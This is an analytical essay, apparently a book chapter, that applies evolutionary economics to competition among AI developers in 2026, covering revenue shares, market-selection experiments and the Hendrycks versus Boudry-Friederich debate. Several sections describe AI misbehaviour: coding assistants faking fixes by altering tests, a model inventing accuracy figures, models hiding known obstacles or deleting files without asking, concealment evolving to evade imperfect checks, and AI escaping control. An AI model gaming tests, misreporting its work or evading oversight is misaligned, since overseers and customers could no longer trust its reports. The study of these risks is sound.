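In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) argued that a firm facing an uncertain future can't maximise profit, as textbooks assume it does, because each option leads to a range of possible profits instead of a single number. But he thought economists could often predict the outcome anyway. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers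 still driving will be, although none of them planned their route.

In Alchian's account, a firm survives if its realised profits are positive. Those profits needn't be the highest possible and may be due to luck, so survival doesn't prove skill. Alchian also expected firms to copy whatever their successful rivals have in common, since they can't tell which features caused the success. A developer might copy the long unattended runs and chatty tone of a rival's coding assistant, even if only one of these features had won customers.

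Selection has a lasting effect only if firms keep doing what helped them survive. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that routines, the regular ways in which a firm produces, hires, invests and does research, play the role that genes play in biology. Much of a routine consists of habits that staff couldn't fully write down, so a firm preserves it mainly by practising it. Profitable firms expand and use their routines on a larger scale, while unprofitable firms contract or search for better routines by experimenting and copying.

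An AI developer's routines include how its researchers run small trials before a big training run and who can stop a launch. Nelson and Winter called their theory "unabashedly Lamarckian" because firms keep the changes they make to their routines, much as Lamarck believed that animals pass on what they acquire during life. Harré (2025) also compares routines to genes in *From Firms to Computation*, and notes that institutional knowledge passes between organisations as well as down the generations. An engineer who changes jobs can take a routine to a rival within weeks, whereas a gene, such as the one that makes cockroaches refuse glucose, spreads only as fast as its carriers breed.

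### The share equation

Suppose a firm's revenue x grows at rate f, so that dx/dt = fx. Its market share s is x divided by the revenue of all firms together. A share grows at the firm's own rate minus the growth rate of the whole market, which gives

ds/dt = s(f − f̄).

The left side is how fast the share changes. The firm's growth rate, f, serves as its fitness, and f̄ is the average growth rate of all firms, weighted by their shares. The bracket is positive only if the firm grows faster than this average, so a firm that doubles its sales still loses share if the market triples. Because the bracket is multiplied by s, a small firm gains few percentage points at first, however fast it grows. Biologists call this the replicator equation. It is the continuous version of the idealised update in the example of the coding assistant's three strategies.

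For two firms, A and B, where s is A's share, the equation becomes

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(f_A − f_B).

The product s(1 − s) is largest when the firms have equal shares, so a given difference in growth rates changes the shares fastest then. If the difference stays constant, the ratio of A's revenue to B's grows exponentially at the rate f_A − f_B.

Like the Price equation, this equation is only an accounting identity. It has no term for why a firm grows, and it would need extra terms to cover new firms and mergers.

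### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and at a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from just over $20 billion to just over $40 billion by August. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined run rate therefore doubled, from 31% to 62%.

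Over those seven months, the ratio of Anthropic's run rate to OpenAI's rose from 0.45 to 1.63, a factor of 3.6. Dividing the natural logarithm of 3.6 by seven gives 0.18, so Anthropic's growth rate was about 18 percentage points a month higher than OpenAI's. When the two firms were level, this difference shifted their shares by 0.25 × 0.18, or about 4.5 percentage points a month.

Then the figures began to conflict. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. With Anthropic at $65 billion, that would cut Anthropic's share to 48%. Anthropic has since disclosed a run rate of about $71 billion for 30 September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. If the *Scoop* figure is right, the two firms would have been almost level in September.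 But OpenAI told investors that month that its run rate was about $50 billion, according to a Russian report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same figure for the end of November, without naming a source.

| Date | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | Anthropic's share | Basis |
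|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 | 9 | 31% | Rounded figures for both firms |
| Midsummer 2026 | 40 | 65 | 62% | Press reports, with an unnamed source for Anthropic |
| 30 September, first version | 70 | 71 | 50% | Unnamed sources for OpenAI, own disclosure for Anthropic |
| 30 September, second version | 50 | 71 | 59% | Reported statement to investors for OpenAI, own disclosure for Anthropic |
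| 31 October | 50 | 81 | 62% | OpenAI's figure assumes no change between September and November |

The $70 billion figure is hard to believe as a measure of sales. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A $70 billion run rate would mean $5.8 billion in September, and August's $40 billion run rate would mean $3.3 billion. That leaves less than $1 billion for July, although OpenAI had averaged $2.2 billion a month in the previous quarter. The higher figure may include contracts signed but not yet billed.

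Quarterly revenue is a better guide than run rates, although only Anthropic's figures come from a public filing. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to figures from The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, which leaves $4.72 billion for the first. Anthropic's share of the two firms' combined revenue was therefore 45% in the first quarter and 63% in the second and third. In the third quarter, OpenAI grew by 49% and Anthropic by 47%, so the bracket in the share equation was close to zero and there was almost no market selection between them.

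The firms also count revenue differently, as Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some such sales. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that about 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If these partners kept, say, a fifth of each sale, removing their portion would lower Anthropic's third-quarter share from 63% to about 61%. They would have to keep 85% for Anthropic's share to fall to OpenAI's level, so accounting alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. All these shares leave out Google, Meta and the makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

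### Did agents drive the growth?

An assistant's persistence can raise revenue directly. Usage-based billing produced 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so an assistant that works through the night earns more than one that stops after three failures. Grandhi, an analyst at GlobalData, writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is driving spending as agents take on longer tasks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal credits Anthropic's lead partly to its coding tool.

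InterCapital, an investment site, reports that Claude Code's run rate passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic's total run rate was $9 billion at the end of December and had more than tripled by the end of March, so in February Claude Code accounted for somewhere between a tenth and just over a quarter of it. Claude Code's run rate wouldn't include revenue from customers who build their own coding agents on Anthropic's models. PitchBook (2026) credits Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding, which makes it a leader in its field, but neither its sales nor its market share shows how much of the company's growth it caused.

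Much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. The increase could come from agents using more tokens, or from companies giving the same chatbot to nine times as many employees.

Model quality may also explain Anthropic's results, since models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links that quarter's slowdown to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models and to the strength of GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation. The investor Dan Niles, quoted by Asianet Newsable, instead attributes Anthropic's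 success to its early decision to sell to businesses, which expect to pay, while OpenAI focused on consumers used to free services.

OpenAI's recovery is no easier to explain. The Straits Times attributes it to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents, which all came at about the same time. Price cuts also make revenue a less reliable measure of usage. If a company halves its price and customers use twice as many tokens, its revenue stays the same while its fitness, measured by usage, doubles. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that people should watch tokens instead of revenue. He has an interest in that measure, but he's right that OpenAI's usage could have been growing in the autumn while its run rate was flat.

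Agentic coding probably explains a large part of Anthropic's rise in early 2026, but none of these figures separates its effect from that of better models or a different kind of customer. A stronger test would give all customers the same model at the same price, cap the agent's working time for half of them, and compare what the two halves spend.

### Investors, chip suppliers and buyers

OpenAI would already have failed by Alchian's standard of positive profits. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. It survives because investors judge it by the profits they expect later. The company has raised $11 billion, enough to cover about one such quarter, in the first part of a funding round that values it at $1.25 trillion. But investors' patience has limits, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI lowered both its valuation target and the amount it hoped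 to raise after September.

Investor funding weakens market selection among current products, because a firm can lose money on its assistants for years if investors believe in the next generation. At Anthropic, investors also have limited power over how the firm is run. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares and make new capital more expensive, but they can't easily replace the managers.

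Access to computing power also selects among firms, because a developer without enough chips can't train its next model or serve all its customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified $5 billion of short-term computing capacity as a primary driver of its third-quarter loss. Short-term capacity costs much more than capacity under long contracts, so some of the growth measured by f was expensive.

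The suppliers often have several interests in the same developer. AMD, Broadcom, Google and others planned to invest a combined $26 billion in Anthropic, which spends heavily on chips and cloud services. Amazon is Anthropic's investor, lender, cloud provider, marketplace, customer and competitor. Anthropic could pay $3 billion a month under an agreement involving SpaceX's AI business, which makes the rival Grok models. A developer that loses customers can thus earn money by renting computers to the firm that won them. A supplier's backing also helps a developer grow, which makes the supplier's judgement look better than it was.

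This selection is less blind than in Alchian's example of the travellers, because a small number of executives decide which firms get resources. But the executives select for financial return and may have no view on how an assistant should behave when a test fails, so their control is not quite like a breeder's.

Acquisitions let a single buyer remove a firm and keep its knowledge. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio as part of its expansion into life sciences. In the share equation, such a purchase would appear as a sudden jump in the buyer's share, though no customer had changed supplier. The acquired firm's routines may not survive, because the buyer may want the staff but not their way of working. Some deals leave the original firm in business. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the chatbot developer Inflection AI, which continued as a smaller business.

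### Few firms, few deaths, much copying

Alchian's example depends on there being thousands of travellers. If only five had left Chicago, perhaps none would have taken the road with petrol, or one might have taken it and then crashed. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so the market can't be relied on to find the best strategy, and one bad launch can outweigh a good routine. Exits are also rare. None of the four developers at the top of Chatbot Arena in March 2026 has gone out of business, although xAI is now part of SpaceX. Most selection among the leaders therefore happens through firms growing or shrinking.

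Traits pass easily between firms, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. If those answers include long attempts at difficult bugs, the new model can learn persistence by imitating them. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms of service brought in 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, and these customers probably include AI developers training on Claude's answers. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its nine-month revenue of $33 billion. Anthropic cut these customers off in August. In the share equation, their payments add to Anthropic's fitness, even though the answers they bought may have trained its competitors' models.

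Copying also reduces the differences that the market selects on. If OpenAI's greater focus on agents made its products more like Anthropic's, that could help explain why the two firms grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter. The trait would then have spread without either firm failing. This spread would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation, because OpenAI's users would have stayed while the product changed. The market can therefore influence firms strongly even when the selection term between them is small, if firms watch the market to decide what to copy.

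### An experiment with real bankruptcies

Unlike the AI industry, the arithmetic market built by Pilgrim and colleagues had 20 competitors, 25 rounds, quick bankruptcies and no investors. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and was removed when its balance fell below zero. The researchers ran both markets and a neutral control with random removals ten times each, using matching sets of questions.

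The payment rules determined which agents could survive. In the market that fined errors, an agent with accuracy p made an average profit of 100 − 500(1 − p) per round, which is positive only if p is above 80%. Agents lost an average of 215 units a round at the starting accuracy of 37% and earned 70 at the final accuracy of 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit. Answers still averaged 160 tokens after 25 rounds, so agents were losing an average of 60 units a round, and answers would probably have become shorter with more rounds.

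Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from accuracy in the neutral condition. The token count also differed significantly in the market that charged for tokens, but not in the market that fined errors, where answers were longer (443 tokens against 383). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection.

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was a correlated trait, like the exploited tests in the search among recipes. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition alone. Nothing was selected in that condition, so the link must come from the language model rather than the market. The link is visible in the surviving prompts. Those from the first market included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while one from the second began "You are a silent calculator".

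Charging for tokens also removed most of the variety. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. On average, the largest lineage made up 93% of the final population, compared with 47% where errors were fined and 32% in the neutral condition. If the payment rule had then changed, further adaptation would have depended mostly on new rewordings.

Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot. The two markets differ in two rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. Agents didn't trade with one another or set prices. No customer refused to pay for a wrong answer, so the second market models work that nobody checks. A coding assistant that cut costs by skipping its reasoning would soon lose subscribers. The experiment supports Alchian's claim that selection can shape behaviour without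 foresight, but it can't show how strongly real markets select among AI firms, which can raise money and copy their rivals before going bankrupt.

### Training for an audience's approval

A developer can also train directly on customers' reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles, with 1,024 training items for each task. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 20, each with a different biography.

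El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to produce the message that most of the simulated people preferred. Text feedback also trained it to predict what those people thought about both messages. The trained models then competed with the originals on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

The table gives some results for text feedback. An advantage of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original.

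| Task and harm | Qwen's advantage | Qwen's harmful messages | Llama's advantage | Llama's harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 points | 0.91% → 1.27% | 5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 points | 5.70% → 7.23% | 4.9 points | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou measured five kinds of harm under both methods and found that harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

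But approval and harm are less closely linked than the title suggests. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen gained only 0.08 points in sales, while its misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's preferences. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much, as the neutral condition does for the arithmetic agents.

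In this experiment, the audience's preferences changed the weights through a single training pass over the data, without any firm growing or closing.

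## How market pressure reaches training, and whether human choice can stop it

Inside a company, customers' preferences usually pass through more steps before they affect a model's weights than they did in El and Zou's experiment. Customers' payments influence what managers ask for, managers' requests influence which tests and practice tasks engineers build, and those tasks produce the rewards that change the weights. People make choices at some of these steps, so in principle they could stop market pressure from reaching the model. Researchers disagree about whether people can do this while their companies compete.

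### From revenue to reward

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant is losing customers to a rival whose assistant works through the night. The sales figures don't explain why customers are leaving, so product managers read cancellation surveys and talk to a few large customers. They conclude that the next version should finish more long tasks unaided, and this becomes the product target.

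Engineers can't train directly on what customers want. Instead, they collect old software projects with known bugs, hide the fixes, and write programs that run each project's tests. They keep some projects as a benchmark for comparing recipes and turn the rest into training environments, simulated workplaces where the assistant practises. A program scores each attempt, and this score, the reward, is the only information about what customers want that reaches the gradient.

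The delays in this table are illustrative.

| Link | What passes along it | Delay | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue to product target | A request to finish more long tasks | 1–3 months | Customers' reasons for leaving, and faults they haven't noticed |
| Product target to benchmark and environments | Projects with automatic tests | 1–3 months | Anything a program can't easily check, such as an honest report |
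| Environments to reward | One number per attempt | Minutes to hours | How the attempt earned its points |
| Reward to new release | Adjusted weights | 2–4 months of training and testing | Situations missing from both the environments and the launch tests |

On these assumptions, a change in revenue takes four to ten months to affect what customers can buy. Since models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, its customers may have stopped using the products they complained about by the time the company responds.

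Managers shorten the delay by guessing what customers will want. If they expect customers to pay for overnight work, they can make it a training target before anyone has bought it. The market then influences training through a forecast, and a wrong forecast can shape a whole model before any customer rejects it.

The loss of information also compounds with each link. Suppose the product target has a correlation of 0.8 with what customers will pay for, the benchmark 0.8 with the target, and the reward 0.8 with the benchmark. If the errors at each link are independent, the correlation between the reward and what customers will pay for is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. In the earlier example of choosing among ten recipes, lowering the score's correlation from 0.8 to 0.51 would reduce the expected gain from 0.062 to 0.039.

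In practice the errors are often correlated. A bug fix that only looks finished can get past a customer in a hurry, a manager watching a demonstration and a program that counts passed tests. This kind of error gets through every stage because each check relies on appearances.

A company can skip most of the steps between the market and training by using customers' reactions as a training signal, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward. This saves time but removes steps where someone might have asked whether the answers customers liked were good for them.

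### What training offers the higher levels

Training also limits market selection, because customers and product teams can choose only among the variants that training has produced. In the Price equation, selection on a trait requires the trait to vary. If every assistant on the market leaves failed tests out of its reports equally often, the covariance between an assistant's growth and its omission rate is zero, however much customers dislike the omissions.

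OpenAI's November 2026 releases come close to this situation. Both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles, so a customer couldn't avoid the fault by switching between the new models. Switching to another company's model might help, unless that company had trained its model on OpenAI's answers and copied the fault.

A training recipe can make a trade-off look unavoidable. Suppose a recipe readily produces assistants that are persistent but reckless, or careful but lazy, and rarely ones that are both persistent and careful. A product team comparing the candidates would conclude that it must give up some persistence to get more care. A different recipe might remove the conflict, but the team can't discover this by comparing candidates from the current one.

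Researchers learn much faster from launch tests than from sales. If a candidate model deletes files without asking during a test, they can build a training environment within days that penalises this. A company that relied on cancellations would learn of the problem only after the model had deleted some customers' files.

### When the levels agree and when they conflict

Several levels of selection favor persistence in coding. It earns reward in training, helps a training recipe win comparisons with others, and attracts paying customers. Claude Code's sales then gave Anthropic both the money and a reason to train for more persistence.

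Even here, what earns a company money doesn't always match what its customers want. When customers pay by the token, a fix that takes two million tokens brings in twice as much as one that takes a million, but the customer wants the shorter one. A company could profit for a while from an assistant that uses more tokens than it needs, until a rival offers one that doesn't.

Faked fixes are a case of conflict, because training can reward them even though no customer wants them. Suppose that at the start of training, 60% of the coding assistant's attempts really fix the bug, 15% fake a fix by altering the test, and 25% visibly fail. The scoring program gives 1 point for a real fix or a fake and 0 for a failure. Under the idealised update, real fixes and fakes grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays at four to one as the failures disappear, leaving 80% real fixes and 20% fakes. The assistant's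 score rises from 75% to 100%, but fakes also become a third more common.

The result is worse if real fixes sometimes fail a badly written test. If a real fix earns 0.9 points on average and a fake always earns 1, then with η = 1 the ratio of fakes to real fixes grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1, at each update. Fakes become as common as real fixes after about 14 updates and outnumber them after that.

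DeepSeek's R1-Zero did something similar when it invented its accuracy figures. A customer who discovered this would probably cancel, so selection among firms would work against the behavior. But customers may need months to notice, and a training run can complete thousands of updates in that time. The company can also lose customers long before the model's weights change, because that happens only when engineers improve the checks and train again.

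### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Competition can also change the criteria a company sets for itself. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment worked like a launch test that a model could fail no matter how much customers wanted it.

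Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible. The new document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July.

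Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also argued that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

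*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company has always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post acknowledges that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and predicts that some of them will be upset.

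Critics thought Anthropic was giving in to market pressure. Futurism wrote that the company had dropped its core safety commitment and might be following its rivals' path. PC Gamer thought part of Anthropic's message was that there was no point in being the only company explicitly committed to safety.

Both sides agree that competition influenced the change but disagree about whether Anthropic should have let it. The company's case depends on the predictions that its rivals would not have slowed down, which is plausible, and that the industry is safer with Anthropic near the front, which is very hard to test. Any developer that considers itself more careful than the others can use the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause, even if all would prefer a general pause. An outsider can't tell from the decision alone whether a company is protecting its safety research or its revenue.

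### Does competition favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks expected competition to erode safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that AI development under competition meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI agents will vary because companies and users adapt them to different jobs. They will resemble their predecessors because developers reuse architectures, data and environments even when they train a model from scratch. Some will spread further than others. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and infers that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

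One of his examples compares an agent told not to break the law with an agent told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would help. Companies that use it gain on their rivals, and the rivals copy it.

One objection is that people decide which agents to build. Hendrycks replies that most of their choices are "a function of competition", because people select whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection in AI. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy supports his claim about competition, because the company changed its criterion and cited its competitors as a reason.

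The argument that competition leads to selfishness is weaker. In his appendix, Hendrycks follows Godfrey-Smith in stating the conditions for natural selection more exactly. A trait evolves this way only if it covaries with how much information an individual leaves behind and partly causes that amount. Persistence easily meets these conditions, because finishing a bug fix earns both reward and subscriptions. Selfishness meets them only if an assistant earns reward or revenue, at some level of selection, by promoting its own spread at people's expense.

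An assistant might write code so tangled that only the same assistant can maintain it, which would make the customer afraid to cancel. Hendrycks gives a similar example of selfish behaviour, in which an AI helps create a system so complicated that only AIs can run it. The assistant would win more renewals, but a training run that scores bug fixes contains no information about next year's renewals. Selection for persistence happens thousands of times in a run, while selection for tangled code would have to happen through sales, with the delays shown in the table. A company could greatly speed up selection for tangled code by making customer retention a training reward.

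An assistant can also be very persistent without being at all selfish. Suppose it works all night to move a customer's records to a new database, then explains that a short script can handle future updates without an AI. It has shown a lot of goal-achieving behaviour and reduced its own future use. Customers would have good reason to recommend it. The assistant that writes tangled code, by contrast, might finish fewer tasks and still keep more subscribers.

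Hendrycks's definition of selfishness includes an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if the AI doesn't know what a person is. Almost any useful assistant could be selfish by that definition. This makes it easy to accept that markets favour selfish AI, but that claim is much weaker than the claim that markets favour AI that resists shutdown. For the stronger claim, he argues that customers will keep an AI that is hard to remove and drop one that is easy to remove. This is plausible, but customers also keep old payroll software because switching is expensive, so an AI can be hard to remove without resisting shutdown.

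### Domestication as the better comparison

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but think this proves very little. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how accurately units are copied and how smoothly small changes lead to improvement. Empires, for example, are a marginal case because they grow and shrink because of their differences but don't clearly reproduce.

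Critics accuse Hendrycks of using a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Dog breeding also meets that definition, even though breeders direct it. They killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds became meek. People likewise control which AI systems get copied, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

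Foresight is the most important difference in Boudry and Friederich's account, and it varies widely along the chain from revenue to reward. Managers and researchers use foresight when they set a target or design an environment. During the run, a program scores tens of thousands of attempts that nobody reads. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. That category fits the automated scoring better than deliberate breeding does, because engineers who reward passed tests can similarly make faked passes more common without planning to.

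Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI changes through large redesigns, while natural selection typically accumulates small variations. A redesign could interrupt a slow build-up of selfishness over many generations. But companies often keep training old weights, which preserves old habits, and a new design that has to pass the same faulty tests is under the same pressure as the old one.

Another of their reasons is horizontal transmission. When developers copy from one another, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". Copying does make it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but it doesn't protect the industry from a harmful trait, because the trait can spread faster by copying than by descent. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to one another in this way.

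Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not erode safety, and they use aviation as an example. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and regulation and liability law also encourage safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich describe nuclear power as another risky technology that became safer, despite early predictions that competition would undermine its standards.

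The comparison works best for harms that everyone can see. A plane crash is public and investigators find the cause, so designers learn most of what went wrong. A faked bug fix may go unnoticed for a year, and the customer may then blame its own programmers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a far wider range of uses than aircraft or reactors, and that its makers understand it less well. They reply that wide use will lead to more kinds of testing, and that breeders always worked without understanding genes, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous. They don't claim that this makes AI safe. By their definition, AI systems that an army bred to be lethal would still be domesticated.

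An AI that understands the selection criteria might hide its selfishness from the breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the argument that selection creates selfishness through deception may be circular. This is a fair reply, but concealment can evolve without a selfish motive. If engineers penalise the fakes they catch in an assistant's work, the fakes they miss still earn reward, and those that remain will be the hardest to detect.

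### Can breeding itself fail?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that it can in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. The Living Library reproduces their definition of evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios resembles Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestication and "going feral".

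In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes Tierra, a simulated world that illustrates an ecosystem scenario. Its programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites, arms races and deception appeared even though nobody picked the winners. The lack of a breeder has done no harm because the programs stay inside a sealed environment.

The paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards such a scenario. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that people set the criterion, but they can still be surprised by what satisfies it.

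According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and his co-authors see an important difference between AI and farm animals. Breeders selected animals for traits, such as milk yield, that didn't affect people's ability to control their reproduction. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape control.

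Boudry responds that developers have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The example shows that ability alone doesn't produce such a desire, but it is weaker evidence about a coding assistant, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An assistant that is good at getting past obstacles may treat a password or a permission rule as one of them. It can do this without any desire for dominance if it is persistent and has access to the customer's systems.

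The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also reports a warning that any imperfect control selects most strongly for ways to escape it, as pesticides select for resistant pests. Suppose a test catches 90 of every 100 faked fixes and the company discards every model it catches cheating. The remaining models may still produce the ten fakes it misses, and running the same test again will catch none of them. A company therefore needs independent tests and needs to keep some of them out of training.

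They also see a problem in selection by different people at different times. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may select for engagement, a criminal for skill at attack, and the market for speed over safety. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, done by many breeders with different tastes, just as thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs without a central plan. He argues that this variety makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type, and he compares the harms to those of cigarettes, which companies made addictive for profit.

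"Many breeders" describes the AI market well, but the breeders are less independent than the farmers were. Developers compete for the same customers and copy one another, and thousands of businesses may build on the same few sets of weights. The comparison with cigarettes also shows that human control over selection protects the public only if the people in control want to protect it or have to. Tobacco companies controlled every stage of production and still sold a product that killed customers.

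PNAS later published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They stress that breeders of complex AI can judge only its "phenotype", or outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. The 3/n rule for clean test records supports this point. They add that useful systems tend to be harder to control, and that AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt and by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They don't call this evolution, but say it allows a transition to an ecosystem scenario.

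They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. He also accepts that selection by outward behaviour is probably unavoidable and carries some risk, though he points out that dog breeders worked this way for millennia.

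He also claims that a language model has nothing at stake when it deceives someone. A moth's deceptive wing pattern helps spread the moth's genes, but he writes that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

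The chain from revenue to reward contradicts this. Suppose an assistant falsely reports that a fix works, and the satisfied user gives it a thumbs-up. If the company trains on the ratings, false reports become more common in the next version. If it doesn't, the user may still renew the subscription, which helps to keep the release on sale. Companies select whole systems when they launch or retire a release. This feedback exists, though it is much slower and less accurate than the moth's, and the company can break it by checking the reports. It doesn't require the model to have inner goals, so Boudry can still be right about those.

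Looking at particular systems could settle much of the dispute. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For the coding assistant, one could ask who sets the score, who can make a copy, and whether anyone can stop all the copies. A company might have complete control over the copying and still have little idea what its score rewards.

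### Are competing breeders free to choose docility?

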